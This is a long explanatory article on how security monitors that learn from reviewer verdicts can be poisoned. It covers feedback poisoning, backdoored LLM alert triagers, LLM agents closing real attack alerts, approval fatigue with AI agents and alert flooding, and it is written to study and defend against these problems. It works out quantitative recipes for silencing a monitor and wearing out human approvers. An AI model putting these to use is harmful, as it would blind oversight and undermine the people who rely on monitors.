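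The second and third rows don't compare equal numbers of poisoned items, although Sanderson and colleagues describe the 1.5% in both as one fixed budget split in different ways. The percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusal examples is only about 22 examples. A clean result after one stage doesn't prove the poison has gone, which is the more useful finding for a monitor because many monitors also learn in stages, first from labelled examples and later from reviewers' verdicts.

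### What real review loops change

Most of these attackers know far more than an ordinary adversary would. The bandit attacker sees every action and every reward, and the label-flipper needs the whole dataset and the model's features. A phisher outside the company usually can't tell whether an email raised an alarm or what the reviewer decided, but a developer whose own code set off the alarm may know both.

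The attacker's ignorance of the environment is a weak defence, though. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who has to estimate the environment, and under some extra conditions the corruption it needs grows no faster than about T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for a million episodes, which is far more than with logarithmic growth but still a share of the total that shrinks as T grows. Rangi and colleagues' attack doesn't depend on which algorithm the learner uses. It sets the reward to zero whenever the learner does anything other than the target action, and an accomplice can imitate this by dismissing every alarm of a certain kind.

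Limited control over the rewards is a bigger obstacle. The bandit attacks can tamper with every alarm, but a corrupt reviewer handles only some of them. Suppose again that 30% of alarms are real and that the monitor goes silent when precision falls below 20%. If the reviewer handles a random share q of the alarms and dismisses them all, the apparent precision is

0.30(1 − q),

which is below 0.20 only if q is more than a third. A reviewer with a smaller share would fail however long the attack went on. The necessary share is 78% if 90% of alarms are real, but only 5% if 21% are. This protection disappears if the monitor can tell which events go to the corrupt reviewer, as in the single-office example.

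The attacks also assume that nobody checks the feedback. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that a statistical test on the rewards would very probably detect existing attacks, including the one by Jun and colleagues. Rangi and colleagues show that a learner with access to verified rewards needs only about log T of them, on average, to recover its normal performance, no matter how much the attacker corrupts. A trusted analyst on a security team could provide these by reviewing some alarms a second time. This would expose an accomplice's false dismissals, but it would not stop truthful poisoning, because the analyst would correctly dismiss the 51 lookalikes again.

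## The errors that follow and why they stay hidden

A successful attack makes a monitor err more often, but people notice some kinds of error much sooner than others. The monitor may become less sensitive to all events, to events from one source, or only to events with a feature the adversary chose. It may also raise too many false alarms.

### Four errors and their signs

Dismissals can raise the alarm threshold generally by reducing the weight of features that most alarms share. The monitor then needs stronger evidence before it flags anything. The sign of this is that alarms of every kind fall while the stream of events stays the same. A team that wants a quieter queue will probably see the fall as progress. In the first phishing example, the higher threshold made the queue much more precise but tripled the number of missed violations, which never reached the queue.

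A monitor has a blind spot when it stops raising alarms about one source or kind of event but treats everything else as before. Suppose the monitor raises about 1,089 alarms a day, and 2% of them, or 22, come from the small office with the corrupt reviewer. Chance alone makes the daily total vary by about 33 either way (the square root of 1,089), so nobody would notice 22 missing alarms in the total. A drop from 22 to 0 would be obvious in the office's own count, but only if somebody looked at it. A company can also sort its alarms by sender, file type, hour or software, and many of those small counts are zero on an ordinary day.

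*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, warns that feeding analysts' verdicts back into detection rules can lead to "suppression drift" and "attacker-controlled blind spots". It cites one concrete example of such a feedback system, but reports that a formal, auditable way to avoid both dangers is still missing.

A triggered miss occurs only when a violation carries a chosen feature, the trigger, such as an odd file name. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The trigger can be so rare in ordinary traffic that no alarm count changes until the adversary uses it. The only sign is that two events identical except for the trigger get different verdicts, and nobody can make that comparison without guessing the trigger. A triggered miss is also more useful to an adversary than most blind spots, because renaming a file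 is much easier than, say, sending email from somebody else's office.

Excess false alarms are the easiest error to notice, because reviewers have to deal with them, but the team's response can cause it to miss real violations. If poisoning triples the share of harmless events that the monitor flags, from 1% to 3%, the queue grows from 1,089 alarms to 3,087. A team that can review only 1,089 could raise the threshold, which makes the monitor less sensitive to everything. Or it could review a random 1,089 of the alarms and find about 32 of the 90 violations in the queue. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, produced both misses and false alarms by poisoning 1% of the training data of a safety classifier that adapts to new attacks, and they note that false alarms may push its operators to accept a lower detection rate.

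### Two models that missed every alert about Alice

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, by Patrick Karlsen and Even Eilertsen, describes an attempt to make language models miss malicious alerts about one user. They wrote 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious programs, 850 of them harmless and 150 malicious. Each alert contained little more than a user's name and a line of text. They then added 100 malicious alerts about a user called Alice, all labeled "benign", and tuned two small language models on the combined set. For comparison, they tuned the same models on only the original 1,000 alerts.

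| | Llama 3.1 8B: overall accuracy | Llama: Alice's malicious alerts missed | Qwen3 4B: overall accuracy | Qwen: Alice's malicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Tuned on clean alerts | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Tuned on poisoned alerts | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models missed every malicious alert about Alice, but the other numbers in the table make it doubtful that this was a perfect backdoor, as Karlsen and Eilertsen call it. Since 85% of the ordinary alerts were harmless, a model that labelled every alert benign would score about 85% on them and also miss every malicious alert about Alice. The poisoned models scored slightly lower than such a model would.

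The accuracy figures also raise the suspicion that poisoning made the models call every alert benign, not only Alice's. Two different models got exactly the same score after poisoning, and that score and Qwen's score before tuning add up to 100%. This would happen if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious, the untuned Qwen called every alert malicious, and both poisoned models called every alert benign. The paper doesn't give the miss rate for other users' malicious alerts, which would show whether this happened.

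Such a broad effect wouldn't be surprising. The poison made up only 9% of the combined alerts, but malicious alerts were scarce, so 40% of them (100 of 250) had the wrong label. A model could fit that data fairly well by learning that malicious-looking alerts are often harmless.

Qwen missed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts even when it was tuned on clean data, so poisoning added only 29 percentage points, compared with 80 for Llama. A security team that found its monitor missing 71% of the attacks on one user's account therefore couldn't conclude that anyone had tampered with the monitor. To measure the effect of poisoning, the team would need a copy of the same model tuned without the poison, which it probably wouldn't have.

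In Karlsen and Eilertsen's scenario, a security team at a critical-infrastructure operator replaces its language model with a supplied, tuned version that does better on a benchmark, without knowing that somebody has already poisoned it. A score of 82.7% looks like an enormous improvement over the untuned model's 18%. The attacker writes the false labels directly, and nobody dismisses an alarm. The experiment is therefore some evidence about how a poisoned monitor might look to its owner, but not about whether dismissals in a review loop could produce one.

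### Missed attacks without any poison

Unpoisoned language models also often dismiss real attacks. In the simulated company described earlier, Canale gave two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, the job of closing false alarms before analysts saw them. Neither model had trained on the company's verdicts. They cut false alarms by about 90%, from 33 a day to about 3. But of the 59 alerts in which the models could see part of an attack, Gemini 4 closed 21 and flash-lite closed 31.

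Closing an alert doesn't always hide the attack, because one attack can set off several alerts. Of the 39 attacks that had produced an alert, Gemini 4 left 12 without any open alert and flash-lite left 17. Canale got much better results from a pipeline that combined evidence from several systems and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. In three simulations, 25 attacks still depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and it hid none of them. In three new simulations, it hid 4 of 23.

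A miss rate of a third is thus quite possible without an adversary, so a poisoned monitor could easily be mistaken for a mediocre one. An owner who looks only at the workload could also mistake it for a good one. In Canale's reinforcement learning experiments, for example, the six runs that made a small model close more alerts about unfamiliar types of attack also made it close more false alarms.

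| Training | False alarms closed | Alerts about familiar attack types closed | Alerts about unseen attack types closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through labelled examples | 89% | 11% | 36% |
| Two passes through labelled examples | 89% | 2% | 13% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning | 94–99% | 14–34% | 43–86% |

In a live system, analysts wouldn't open the alerts that the model had closed, so they wouldn't know the figures in the last two columns. They would see only a shorter queue, and the models trained with reinforcement learning were the best at shortening it. The safest model, with two passes through the labelled examples, would have looked no better than the model with one pass.

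The models' stated confidence didn't help expose the errors either. Every tuned model gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because all the labelled examples contained that number.

Canale also made the penalty for closing an attack alert five times larger. In one pair of runs, wrongful closures of unseen types fell from 57% to 43%, but in another they rose from 68% to 70%. This may be partly because this form of reinforcement learning compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales the differences between their rewards. If some answers close the alert, the rest send it to an analyst, and their rewards differ in no other way, rescaling cancels the size of the penalty. Because the results were mixed, it is uncertain whether the reward caused the extra closures.

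*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* suggests that models dismiss real attacks because they treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the alert is harmless. When an agent searched for activity around an attack alert and found no records, four of the five approaches tested closed the alert at least 88% of the time. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. The agents made about as many searches before closing an alert as before passing it on, even though closing it usually ends the investigation.

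Asking an agent to check its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 right ones wrong. The agents mostly reinterpreted the evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

Code scanners' results can be just as hard to interpret. Evron (2026) points out in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* that an empty report looks the same whether the code is clean or the software dropped a finding, and that an old "false positive" status can override a new finding when a bug returns.

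### Apples that nobody tastes

The apple-tasting problem introduced earlier explains why a monitor can't correct these errors just by continuing to learn. A packing plant can't sell a tasted apple, but if it tastes too few, bad apples go to market. *Apple Tasting Revisited* traces the problem to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 1992 and applies it to card fraud, where a company must investigate a payment to find out straight away whether it is fraudulent.

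The costs determine when an alarm is worthwhile. Let a false alarm cost 1, a missed violation cost m and a caught violation cost c, which covers the work of dealing with it. If an event has probability p of being a violation, an alarm costs (1 − p) + cp on average, and silence costs mp. The alarm is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + m − c).

In the worked example m − c is 4, which gives the same threshold of 0.20 as before.

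This rule is right when p is known, but a real monitor has to estimate p. Under one-sided feedback, the estimate changes only when the monitor raises an alarm.

After the 51 lookalikes, 30 of the monitor's 151 alarms about urgent emails had been real, so it estimated their precision at 0.199 and stopped raising them. If the adversary then stopped sending lookalikes, the true precision of an alarm would return to 0.30. But the monitor would receive no verdicts because it raises no alarms, so its estimate would still be 0.199 a year later.

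Very little would be needed to correct it. If the monitor flagged k more of these emails and 30% were phishing, its estimate would become

(30 + 0.3k) / (151 + k),

which is above 0.20 as soon as k is greater than 2. One report from a victim could be enough, provided that it reached the training data, because 31 out of 152 is 0.204. An adversary can guard against such accidents by sending more lookalikes. After 100 of them the estimate would be 0.15, and it would take 13 victims' reports, or more than 100 ordinary alarms, to bring it back above the threshold.

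Deleting old data might not solve the problem. If a monitor trained only on the past year's verdicts, both the lookalikes and the 30 confirmed phishing emails would eventually drop out of its training data. Its behaviour on this kind of email would then depend on what it had learned from other kinds.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a learner can get stuck like this without an adversary. It studies a "greedy" learner, which updates only on the cases it flags and never flags a case just to learn from it. In the proof, one kind of case makes up a tenth of the stream, shares no features with the rest, and is only just worth flagging. The learner starts with a random sample of labelled cases, and there is a fixed chance that noise in this sample pushes its estimate for that kind below the cutoff. If that happens, it never flags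 that kind, so its expected loss grows in proportion to how long it runs.

Bad luck could also make the phishing monitor's estimate too low. If it started with honest verdicts on only 20 of the urgent emails, there would be an 11% chance that three or fewer were phishing, which would put its estimate below 0.20. With 100 verdicts, the chance of an estimate that low falls below 1%, but an adversary with enough lookalikes could still cause one deliberately.

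Some learners do better than the greedy learner in the proof, whose loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of events. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a class of rules as learnable if some learner's regret, its number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class, grows more slowly than the number of events. The greedy learner doesn't meet a standard like this. *Apple Tasting Revisited* classifies the problem as "easy" because the best methods keep the extra loss to the order of √T over T events, or about 1,000 for a million events, ignoring constants. These methods sometimes flag an event just to learn about it.

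The greedy approach sometimes does well in practice. Helmbold and colleagues proposed flagging a few extra cases at random, less often over time. According to Jiang and colleagues, Sculley compared this with a simple greedy strategy for filtering spam and found the greedy strategy more effective. One possible reason is that different kinds of spam share many words, so a verdict on one kind also corrects mistakes about another. If so, a greedy monitor is most likely to stay wrong about a kind of violation that resembles nothing else in the queue.

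### Measuring a monitor by the cases it flagged

One-sided feedback also distorts the measurements people use to check a monitor. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, which arises when someone's decisions determine which outcomes become known. The data for evaluating a new system then come from the decision system it is supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

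Suppose a team estimates what share of violations its monitor catches using only the reviewers' verdicts. In the first phishing example, the monitor flagged 90 violations. The team knows of no others, so the monitor appears to catch 90 out of 90. After the threshold rises, it appears to catch 70 out of 70. The measured rate stays at 100%, while the true rate falls from 90% to 70%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they open.

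Medicine has the same difficulty. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns patients whose doctors have to judge their chances of neurological recovery. Treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed, so the observed patients aren't a random sample, and a model's score on them can be misleading. For the other patients, the researchers had to rely on experts' guesses about what would have happened.

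A model can still make predictions about cases without labels, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes these predictions as extrapolation, which may be wrong. It also discusses an evaluation method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses disagreement between human decision-makers. When one person acts and another doesn't, the outcomes the first reveals can help fill in those the second leaves unknown. A company that runs every email through the same monitor has no such disagreement to use, unless somebody also checks a sample of the emails the monitor ignored.

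More data of the same kind may not help. Insurers usually investigate the claims that their model rates most likely to be fraudulent, and only an investigation establishes fraud with much certainty. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated this process in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. When the insurer always investigated the most suspicious claims, its model seemed unable to learn the true link between a claim's characteristics and fraud, however many claims were investigated. The model seemed to learn the link correctly when the insurer chose claims at random but gave suspicious ones a higher chance of selection. Revelas and colleagues also proved that the same updating formula can be used in both cases, so the difference came from which claims were investigated.

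People who maintain detection rules by hand have a similar problem. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that when maintainers of the SigmaHQ rules withdrew an exclusion, they did so within the first year 76% of the time and almost never after about two years. They suggest this is because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops the rule from firing on the events that would show the exclusion to be a mistake.

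Maintainers also didn't seem to pay more attention to the riskiest exclusions. Some rules are the only ones in the collection that cover a particular attack technique, so no other rule can catch what their exclusions let through. Of 71 exclusions in these rules, 63 were still in force at the end of the study, and they lasted about as long as exclusions in other rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran didn't test their explanation directly, and some of the exclusions presumably lasted because they were still correct.

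## When the reviewers learn to dismiss

False alarms can lead reviewers, as well as the monitor, to ignore real violations. In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' card details. Target had recently bought a $1.6 million detection system, which raised an alarm. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Target's security centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it, perhaps because staff didn't trust the system.

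Retraining the monitor wouldn't have helped, because it was still raising alarms. A stream of false alarms can teach a monitor to raise fewer alarms while also teaching reviewers to dismiss the ones it still raises. If the monitor trains on those reviewers' verdicts, their dismissals also teach it to raise fewer alarms.

### Skill and strictness

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two reasons a reviewer might miss a violation. The theory assumes that every event gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Violations look more suspicious on average than harmless events, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is how suspicious an event has to look before the reviewer confirms the alarm.

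A reviewer who is too tired to follow the evidence loses sensitivity, and so dismisses more real violations and wrongly confirms more harmless events. Reviewers can also follow the evidence well but demand more of it before they confirm a violation. This stricter criterion makes them dismiss more real violations but wrongly confirm fewer harmless events.

Rarity alone can justify a stricter criterion. If impressions follow a bell curve in both groups and a share p of alarms is real, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should confirm an event that looks more suspicious than the average harmless one by at least

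d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

standard deviations. The second term is zero when half the alarms are real, and it grows as real ones become rarer. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the formula gives these error rates:

| Share of alarms that are real | Violations dismissed | Harmless events confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 30% | 28% | 8% |
| 20% | 38% | 5% |
| 8% | 59% | 1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. In the last row, where precision is close to that of the first phishing queue, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by dismissing most of the real violations.

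A missed intrusion does much more harm than a wasted hour, so a security team doesn't simply want the fewest mistakes. If the reviewer treats a miss as ten times as bad as a wrong confirmation, the share of violations dismissed in the last row falls from 59% to 18%, but the reviewer wrongly confirms 14% of harmless events. This approach depends on whether people still treat misses as much worse after hundreds of false alarms.

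### Missing what is rarely there

In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search artificial baggage images for targets. Cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets they missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

People seem to miss rare targets because they become stricter about reporting them, not because they become less able to spot them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where 40% to 60% of searches contained a target with one where 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets,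 didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices showed no clear difference.

The true shift may be smaller than estimated. Larger studies tended to find smaller shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

When researchers told people after every search whether they had been right, the criterion shifted by nearly one standard deviation more than it did without feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback keeps reminding people how rare targets are, because most of it confirms that nothing was there.

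Findings conflict when people get no feedback. Levari and colleagues had people sort items one at a time, and when one category became rarer, people began to count more borderline items as belonging to it, the opposite of the rare-target effect. In more recent tasks, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed the strict bias but didn't reverse it. Seeing many harmless events might therefore make some reviewers more suspicious, at least if nobody tells them the events were harmless.

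Security reviewers are somewhere in between. They seldom hear about the violations they dismissed, but a colleague or customer may well tell them that another alarm was false. They also spend minutes reading records, whereas most of these experiments used quick searches of images, so the effect may differ in size for them.

Incentives can help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when some targets carried higher rewards than others, although rarity still affected their performance more than reward did.

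The cry-wolf effect is a separate problem, in which people stop responding to a warning at all. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described his experiments on it in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. His volunteers expected an electric shock that never came, and they reacted with less fear to the next warning. But a reviewer who no longer feels alarmed may still investigate a warning and judge it properly.

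### What analysts say and do

Security analysts disagree about how much false alarms bother them. Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners didn't consider them a significant problem. But 14 of the 20 practitioners surveyed by Alahmadi and colleagues agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and only two disagreed. The "99%" in their study's title is one analyst's estimate, from interviews with 21 people at seven security centres. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a false alarm, since most of these alarms were the benign triggers described earlier.

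The interviews also suggest that analysts face pressure both to dismiss alarms and to pass them on. Some security centres judge their staff by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. But analysts who monitored other companies' networks described passing on doubtful alarms because they were afraid of looking incompetent or incurring fines. Their employers had made the personal consequences of a miss worse, which should make the criterion less strict.

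In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) measured how often analysts were wrong, which neither the survey nor the interviews did. They showed 12 employees of a security centre actual alarms from that centre and asked whether each one indicated a real security problem. The analysts answered correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their answers correctly.

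Whether a 17% error rate helps an adversary depends on which errors the reviewer makes. Take the earlier queue of 100 alarms, 30 of them real, and suppose the reviewer gets 17% of each group wrong. The reviewer confirms about 25 real violations and 12 harmless events, or 37 alarms in all. This feedback would overstate the precision of the monitor's alarms, so the monitor would keep raising them. Errors made at the same rate in both groups can therefore keep a monitor from falling silent. The adversary needs reviewers who err mostly by dismissing real violations, which is what a stricter criterion for confirming alarms produces.

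### Approving an agent's next step

People who use AI agents now face a similar queue, because many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Approving a request is like dismissing an alarm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving requests stop paying close attention to them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user's settings approved actions automatically, sometimes because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. People file reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers can't show how often tired users approve something harmful, but they suggest that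 many users had stopped reviewing altogether, which is more extreme than adopting a stricter criterion.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, even when it looks like trust. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions earlier work on predicting people's future data-access choices from their previous decisions. A system that learns from such decisions would treat an approval given out of fatigue as a preference.

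According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. The direct evidence is more limited than this suggests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests that developers review requests less closely as the requests accumulate, but only as a hypothesis for others to test.

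If the hypothesis is right, asking people to review more requests can make them less safe. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, of which 10 are harmful. If a filter forwards only the 40 it rates riskiest, those might include eight of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer who stops 90% of those would stop about seven. A reviewer who judges all 200 and is so tired that they stop only half of the harmful ones would stop five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more careful model, but its model also relies on an assumption about how quickly people tire.

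### Flooding on purpose

An adversary might deliberately try to cause this. In *Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), researchers working with the US Army Research Lab attacked a simulated security centre by sending it extra alerts. The centre used reinforcement learning to decide when to call in more analysts, aiming to keep the average wait under four hours. It normally received 1,919 alerts an hour and could inspect 1,920, plus up to 28,800 extra over two weeks. The attacker, also trained by reinforcement learning, could see the backlog and how many extra inspections remained.

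The flood failed when the attacker could send no more extra alerts than the centre had extra inspections. Even if the attacker sent them all within a few hours, the wait never reached three hours in 500 simulated runs. With 10% more extra alerts, the attacker pushed the wait above four hours 22% of the time. The centre had so little slack that this took only 31,680 extra alerts, 5% more than the normal flow.

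The attacker also found a way that took less effort. The centre could add inspections only in blocks of 60, so the attacker sent alerts in blocks of 30. The centre overreacted, used up its extra inspections and then fell behind. The wait exceeded four hours 12% of the time. After Shah and colleagues retrained the centre's software on this attack, the wait stayed under two hours 95% of the time.

The simulated analysts never got tired and spent the same time on every alert. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can delay the review of a real violation, but not that a flood of alerts makes people dismiss one.

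MITRE's entry on chaff data likewise lists wasted time as the harm. Its current wording also covers flooding AI agents with minor events or actions that need a human's approval. An older copy kept by CIRCL, a computer-security centre in Luxembourg, doesn't mention this. The Singapore Consensus cites work that goes further, in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

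### How false reports changed curl

A flood of reports can change how people handle them even if nobody intends it. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data with an estimated 30 billion installations. From April 2019, the project paid outsiders for reporting security vulnerabilities. This bug bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000.

For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model, and complained that human reports were getting worse too. Three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. Eight reports arrived in one week, which meant 12 to 96 hours of work for the team. Some members might have only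 three hours a week to give.

Many of the senders seemed to believe they were helping, and others presumably wanted the money. Their reports could do damage without any of them wanting curl to ignore real vulnerabilities. Stenberg ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, and the project promised to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent in slop. He doesn't report that the team wrongly dismissed a real vulnerability, but ending the bounty removed a reason to report one, even for honest researchers who needed the money.

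By April, the slop had stopped being a problem. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the confirmed rate back at 15% to 16%, with reports arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Almost every report now involved AI, and the AI tools had improved over the same months, so the end of the bounty may not explain the recovery.

The good reports were exhausting as well. False reports had led curl to end its bounty, but the number of true ones led it to stop accepting vulnerability reports altogether for the month of July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he couldn't yet say whether attackers had benefited. He reported that by November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in the entire life of the bounty.

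Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others, faced a similar flood. Its review queue grew by 334% in three weeks, mostly because of poor reports. In March 2026, it responded by introducing 30-day suspensions for anyone who submits ten invalid reports in a row. This probably saves a lot of work, but it also blocks any valid reports from that person during the suspension.

### From tired reviewers to false labels

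Alahmadi and colleagues recommend feeding analysts' verdicts on false alarms back into the monitor, so that it learns what a particular organisation considers harmless. If a tired reviewer wrongly dismisses an alarm, the monitor then learns from a false label. No published study seems to have measured how often this happens, but the earlier phishing example gives some idea of the possible effect.

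That monitor goes silent once reviewers confirm fewer than 20% of its alarms. It starts with 100 alarms, 30 of them real, so an adversary facing a perfect reviewer needs 51 lookalikes to silence it. With the reviewer in the table above, whose d′ is 2, the adversary needs 57 if the reviewer's criterion never changes, because the reviewer wrongly confirms a few of them. If the criterion tightens as violations become a smaller share of the queue, 27 are enough.

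With those 27 in the queue, the stricter criterion makes the reviewer dismiss about two more of the phishing emails and wrongly confirm about two fewer of the harmless ones. Both changes train the monitor to flag fewer emails. In total, about ten of the 30 phishing emails are wrongly labelled harmless, although the adversary has no accomplice and has sent only harmless mail. A real reviewer wouldn't adjust their criterion this smoothly, and one who kept in mind the harm a missed violation can do would dismiss fewer of them.

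An adversary who tires out the reviewers also doesn't have to imitate the violation, because any alarm can use up a reviewer's attention. The adversary could flood the queue with unrelated alarms and send a real phishing email in the middle of them. If the reviewer dismisses it, the monitor gets a false label on exactly the kind of email the adversary wants it to ignore. In the worked example, that one label does as much damage as five lookalikes. But a flood is easy to notice, and a team that notices one can throw out that day's verdicts.

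## Checking the feedback before and after training

Auditing feedback starts with a record of when each verdict came in and whether the monitor has already trained on it. Without this record, a team can't throw out a bad day's verdicts. The team can also test each new version of the monitor before releasing it, and keep looking for missed violations afterwards.

### Records and limits

A useful record of a verdict includes the reviewer's name, the time, the event and the evidence the reviewer saw. If a reviewer turns out to be corrupt, the team can use these records to find everything that person judged and retrain the monitor without it.

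Microsoft's triage agent keeps most of this information. Its feedback page lists who submitted each entry and when, how the analyst changed the agent's classification, what the analyst wrote, and the lesson the software generated from it. Each entry also includes the number of the original alert, so an auditor can find the email. Undoing a large attack would be slow, though, because an administrator can reject only one entry at a time. Removing the agent is quicker, but it deletes all the feedback, including the good lessons.

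Unlike records, which help once somebody has noticed a problem, limits on each user's influence over training work beforehand. Bursztein advises designers to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. They can cap the number of examples from each user, or give less weight to each additional example from the same user.

Designers could also apply such limits to the people who cause events. In the running example, suppose the original 100 emails all came from different senders, and the kth alarm about a sender counts as 1/k of an alarm. If the 51 lookalikes all come from one sender, they count as about 4.5 alarms, and the monitor keeps raising alarms. An adversary who sends ten lookalikes from each address would need 18 addresses to stop the alarms.

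That takes more work, but spammers who control thousands of hijacked accounts could easily do it. The limit also slows learning from honest feedback, so a harmless newsletter that sets off the monitor every day would keep doing so for much longer.

A cap on each reviewer's share of the verdicts has to apply within each kind of event. The corrupt reviewer from the small office gives only 2% of all verdicts, which almost any overall cap would allow, but gives every verdict about that office. A strict cap within the office would stop this, but in a small team only one person may understand a particular system, and the cap would discard that person's expertise.

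A team can also catch false verdicts by having a second analyst recheck a random sample of dismissals. If an accomplice wrongly dismisses 11 phishing emails and the second analyst rechecks 20% of all dismissals, there is a 91% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 11. At 10%, the chance is 69%. One wrong dismissal could be an honest mistake, so after finding one, the team would need to recheck more of that reviewer's work.

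### Suspending abusive reporters

The strictest way to limit people's influence is to ignore them altogether, and European law sometimes requires this. The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. In the Council of the European Union's text, Article 23 requires a platform to stop processing notices and complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. A notice reports content as illegal, while a complaint contests a platform's decision, such as removing a post. The rule can therefore apply both to people who cause false alarms and to people who falsely dismiss correct ones.

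The platform must first give a warning, and the suspension can last only for a reasonable period. The platform must also judge each case separately, considering at least how many unfounded submissions the person made, what share of their total submissions these were, how serious the misuse was and, if possible, what the person intended. Considering the share protects honest people who report a lot, because 50 unfounded notices are only 1% of the total for someone who sent 5,000.

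Bugcrowd's rule of ten invalid reports in a row is cruder. If 15% of a researcher's reports are valid, about the average for curl, there is a 20% chance that any given ten in a row would all be invalid.

Even a careful suspension means that the platform ignores the person's valid notices too. Honest users can easily send unfounded notices. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites research showing that users often have to classify content as illegal without any legal expertise. The word "manifestly" should protect most of these users if platforms apply it properly.

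It is hard to tell whether they do. Platforms must publish how many people they suspend, but not how many of those suspensions were deserved. The accounting firm KPMG found that Article 23 was among the provisions with the most negative opinions in platforms' audits. Trujillo and colleagues studied the first standardised transparency reports from eight large social media platforms and found problems with consistency and completeness in all of them, but didn't analyse the suspension counts.

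Article 22 of the Act also requires platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise and independence. If a platform tells the regulator that a flagger has sent many inaccurate notices, the regulator can open an investigation and must suspend the flagger's status until the investigation ends.

These rules would do little against most of the attacks described so far. They cover services that spread information to the public, so votes on private email seem to fall outside them. They also don't apply to an adversary whose reports are all true.

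### Reviewing lessons before storing them

Stored lessons deserve closer scrutiny than single verdicts because they affect more reports. Microsoft's agent can close reports based on a bad lesson until an administrator notices and rejects it, whereas Semgrep's scanner doesn't use a memory suggested by a developer's dismissal until an administrator approves it.

Microsoft's check for conflicts with earlier feedback could stop an accomplice from contradicting an established lesson, but it also protects bad lessons. If a bad lesson came first, an honest analyst who tries to correct it will get the conflict warning and must either reword the correction or have an administrator reject the old lesson. The warning does at least point the analyst to the bad lesson.

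Semgrep's administrators can preview what a suggested memory would do, and can limit it to one project, one detection rule or one class of vulnerability. In an example from Semgrep's *Imagine zero false positive SAST*, a single memory marks 580 of more than 3,000 findings as false positives. If 5% of those 580 were real vulnerabilities, an administrator who opened 59 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the preview only covers existing findings, so it can't include vulnerable files added later.

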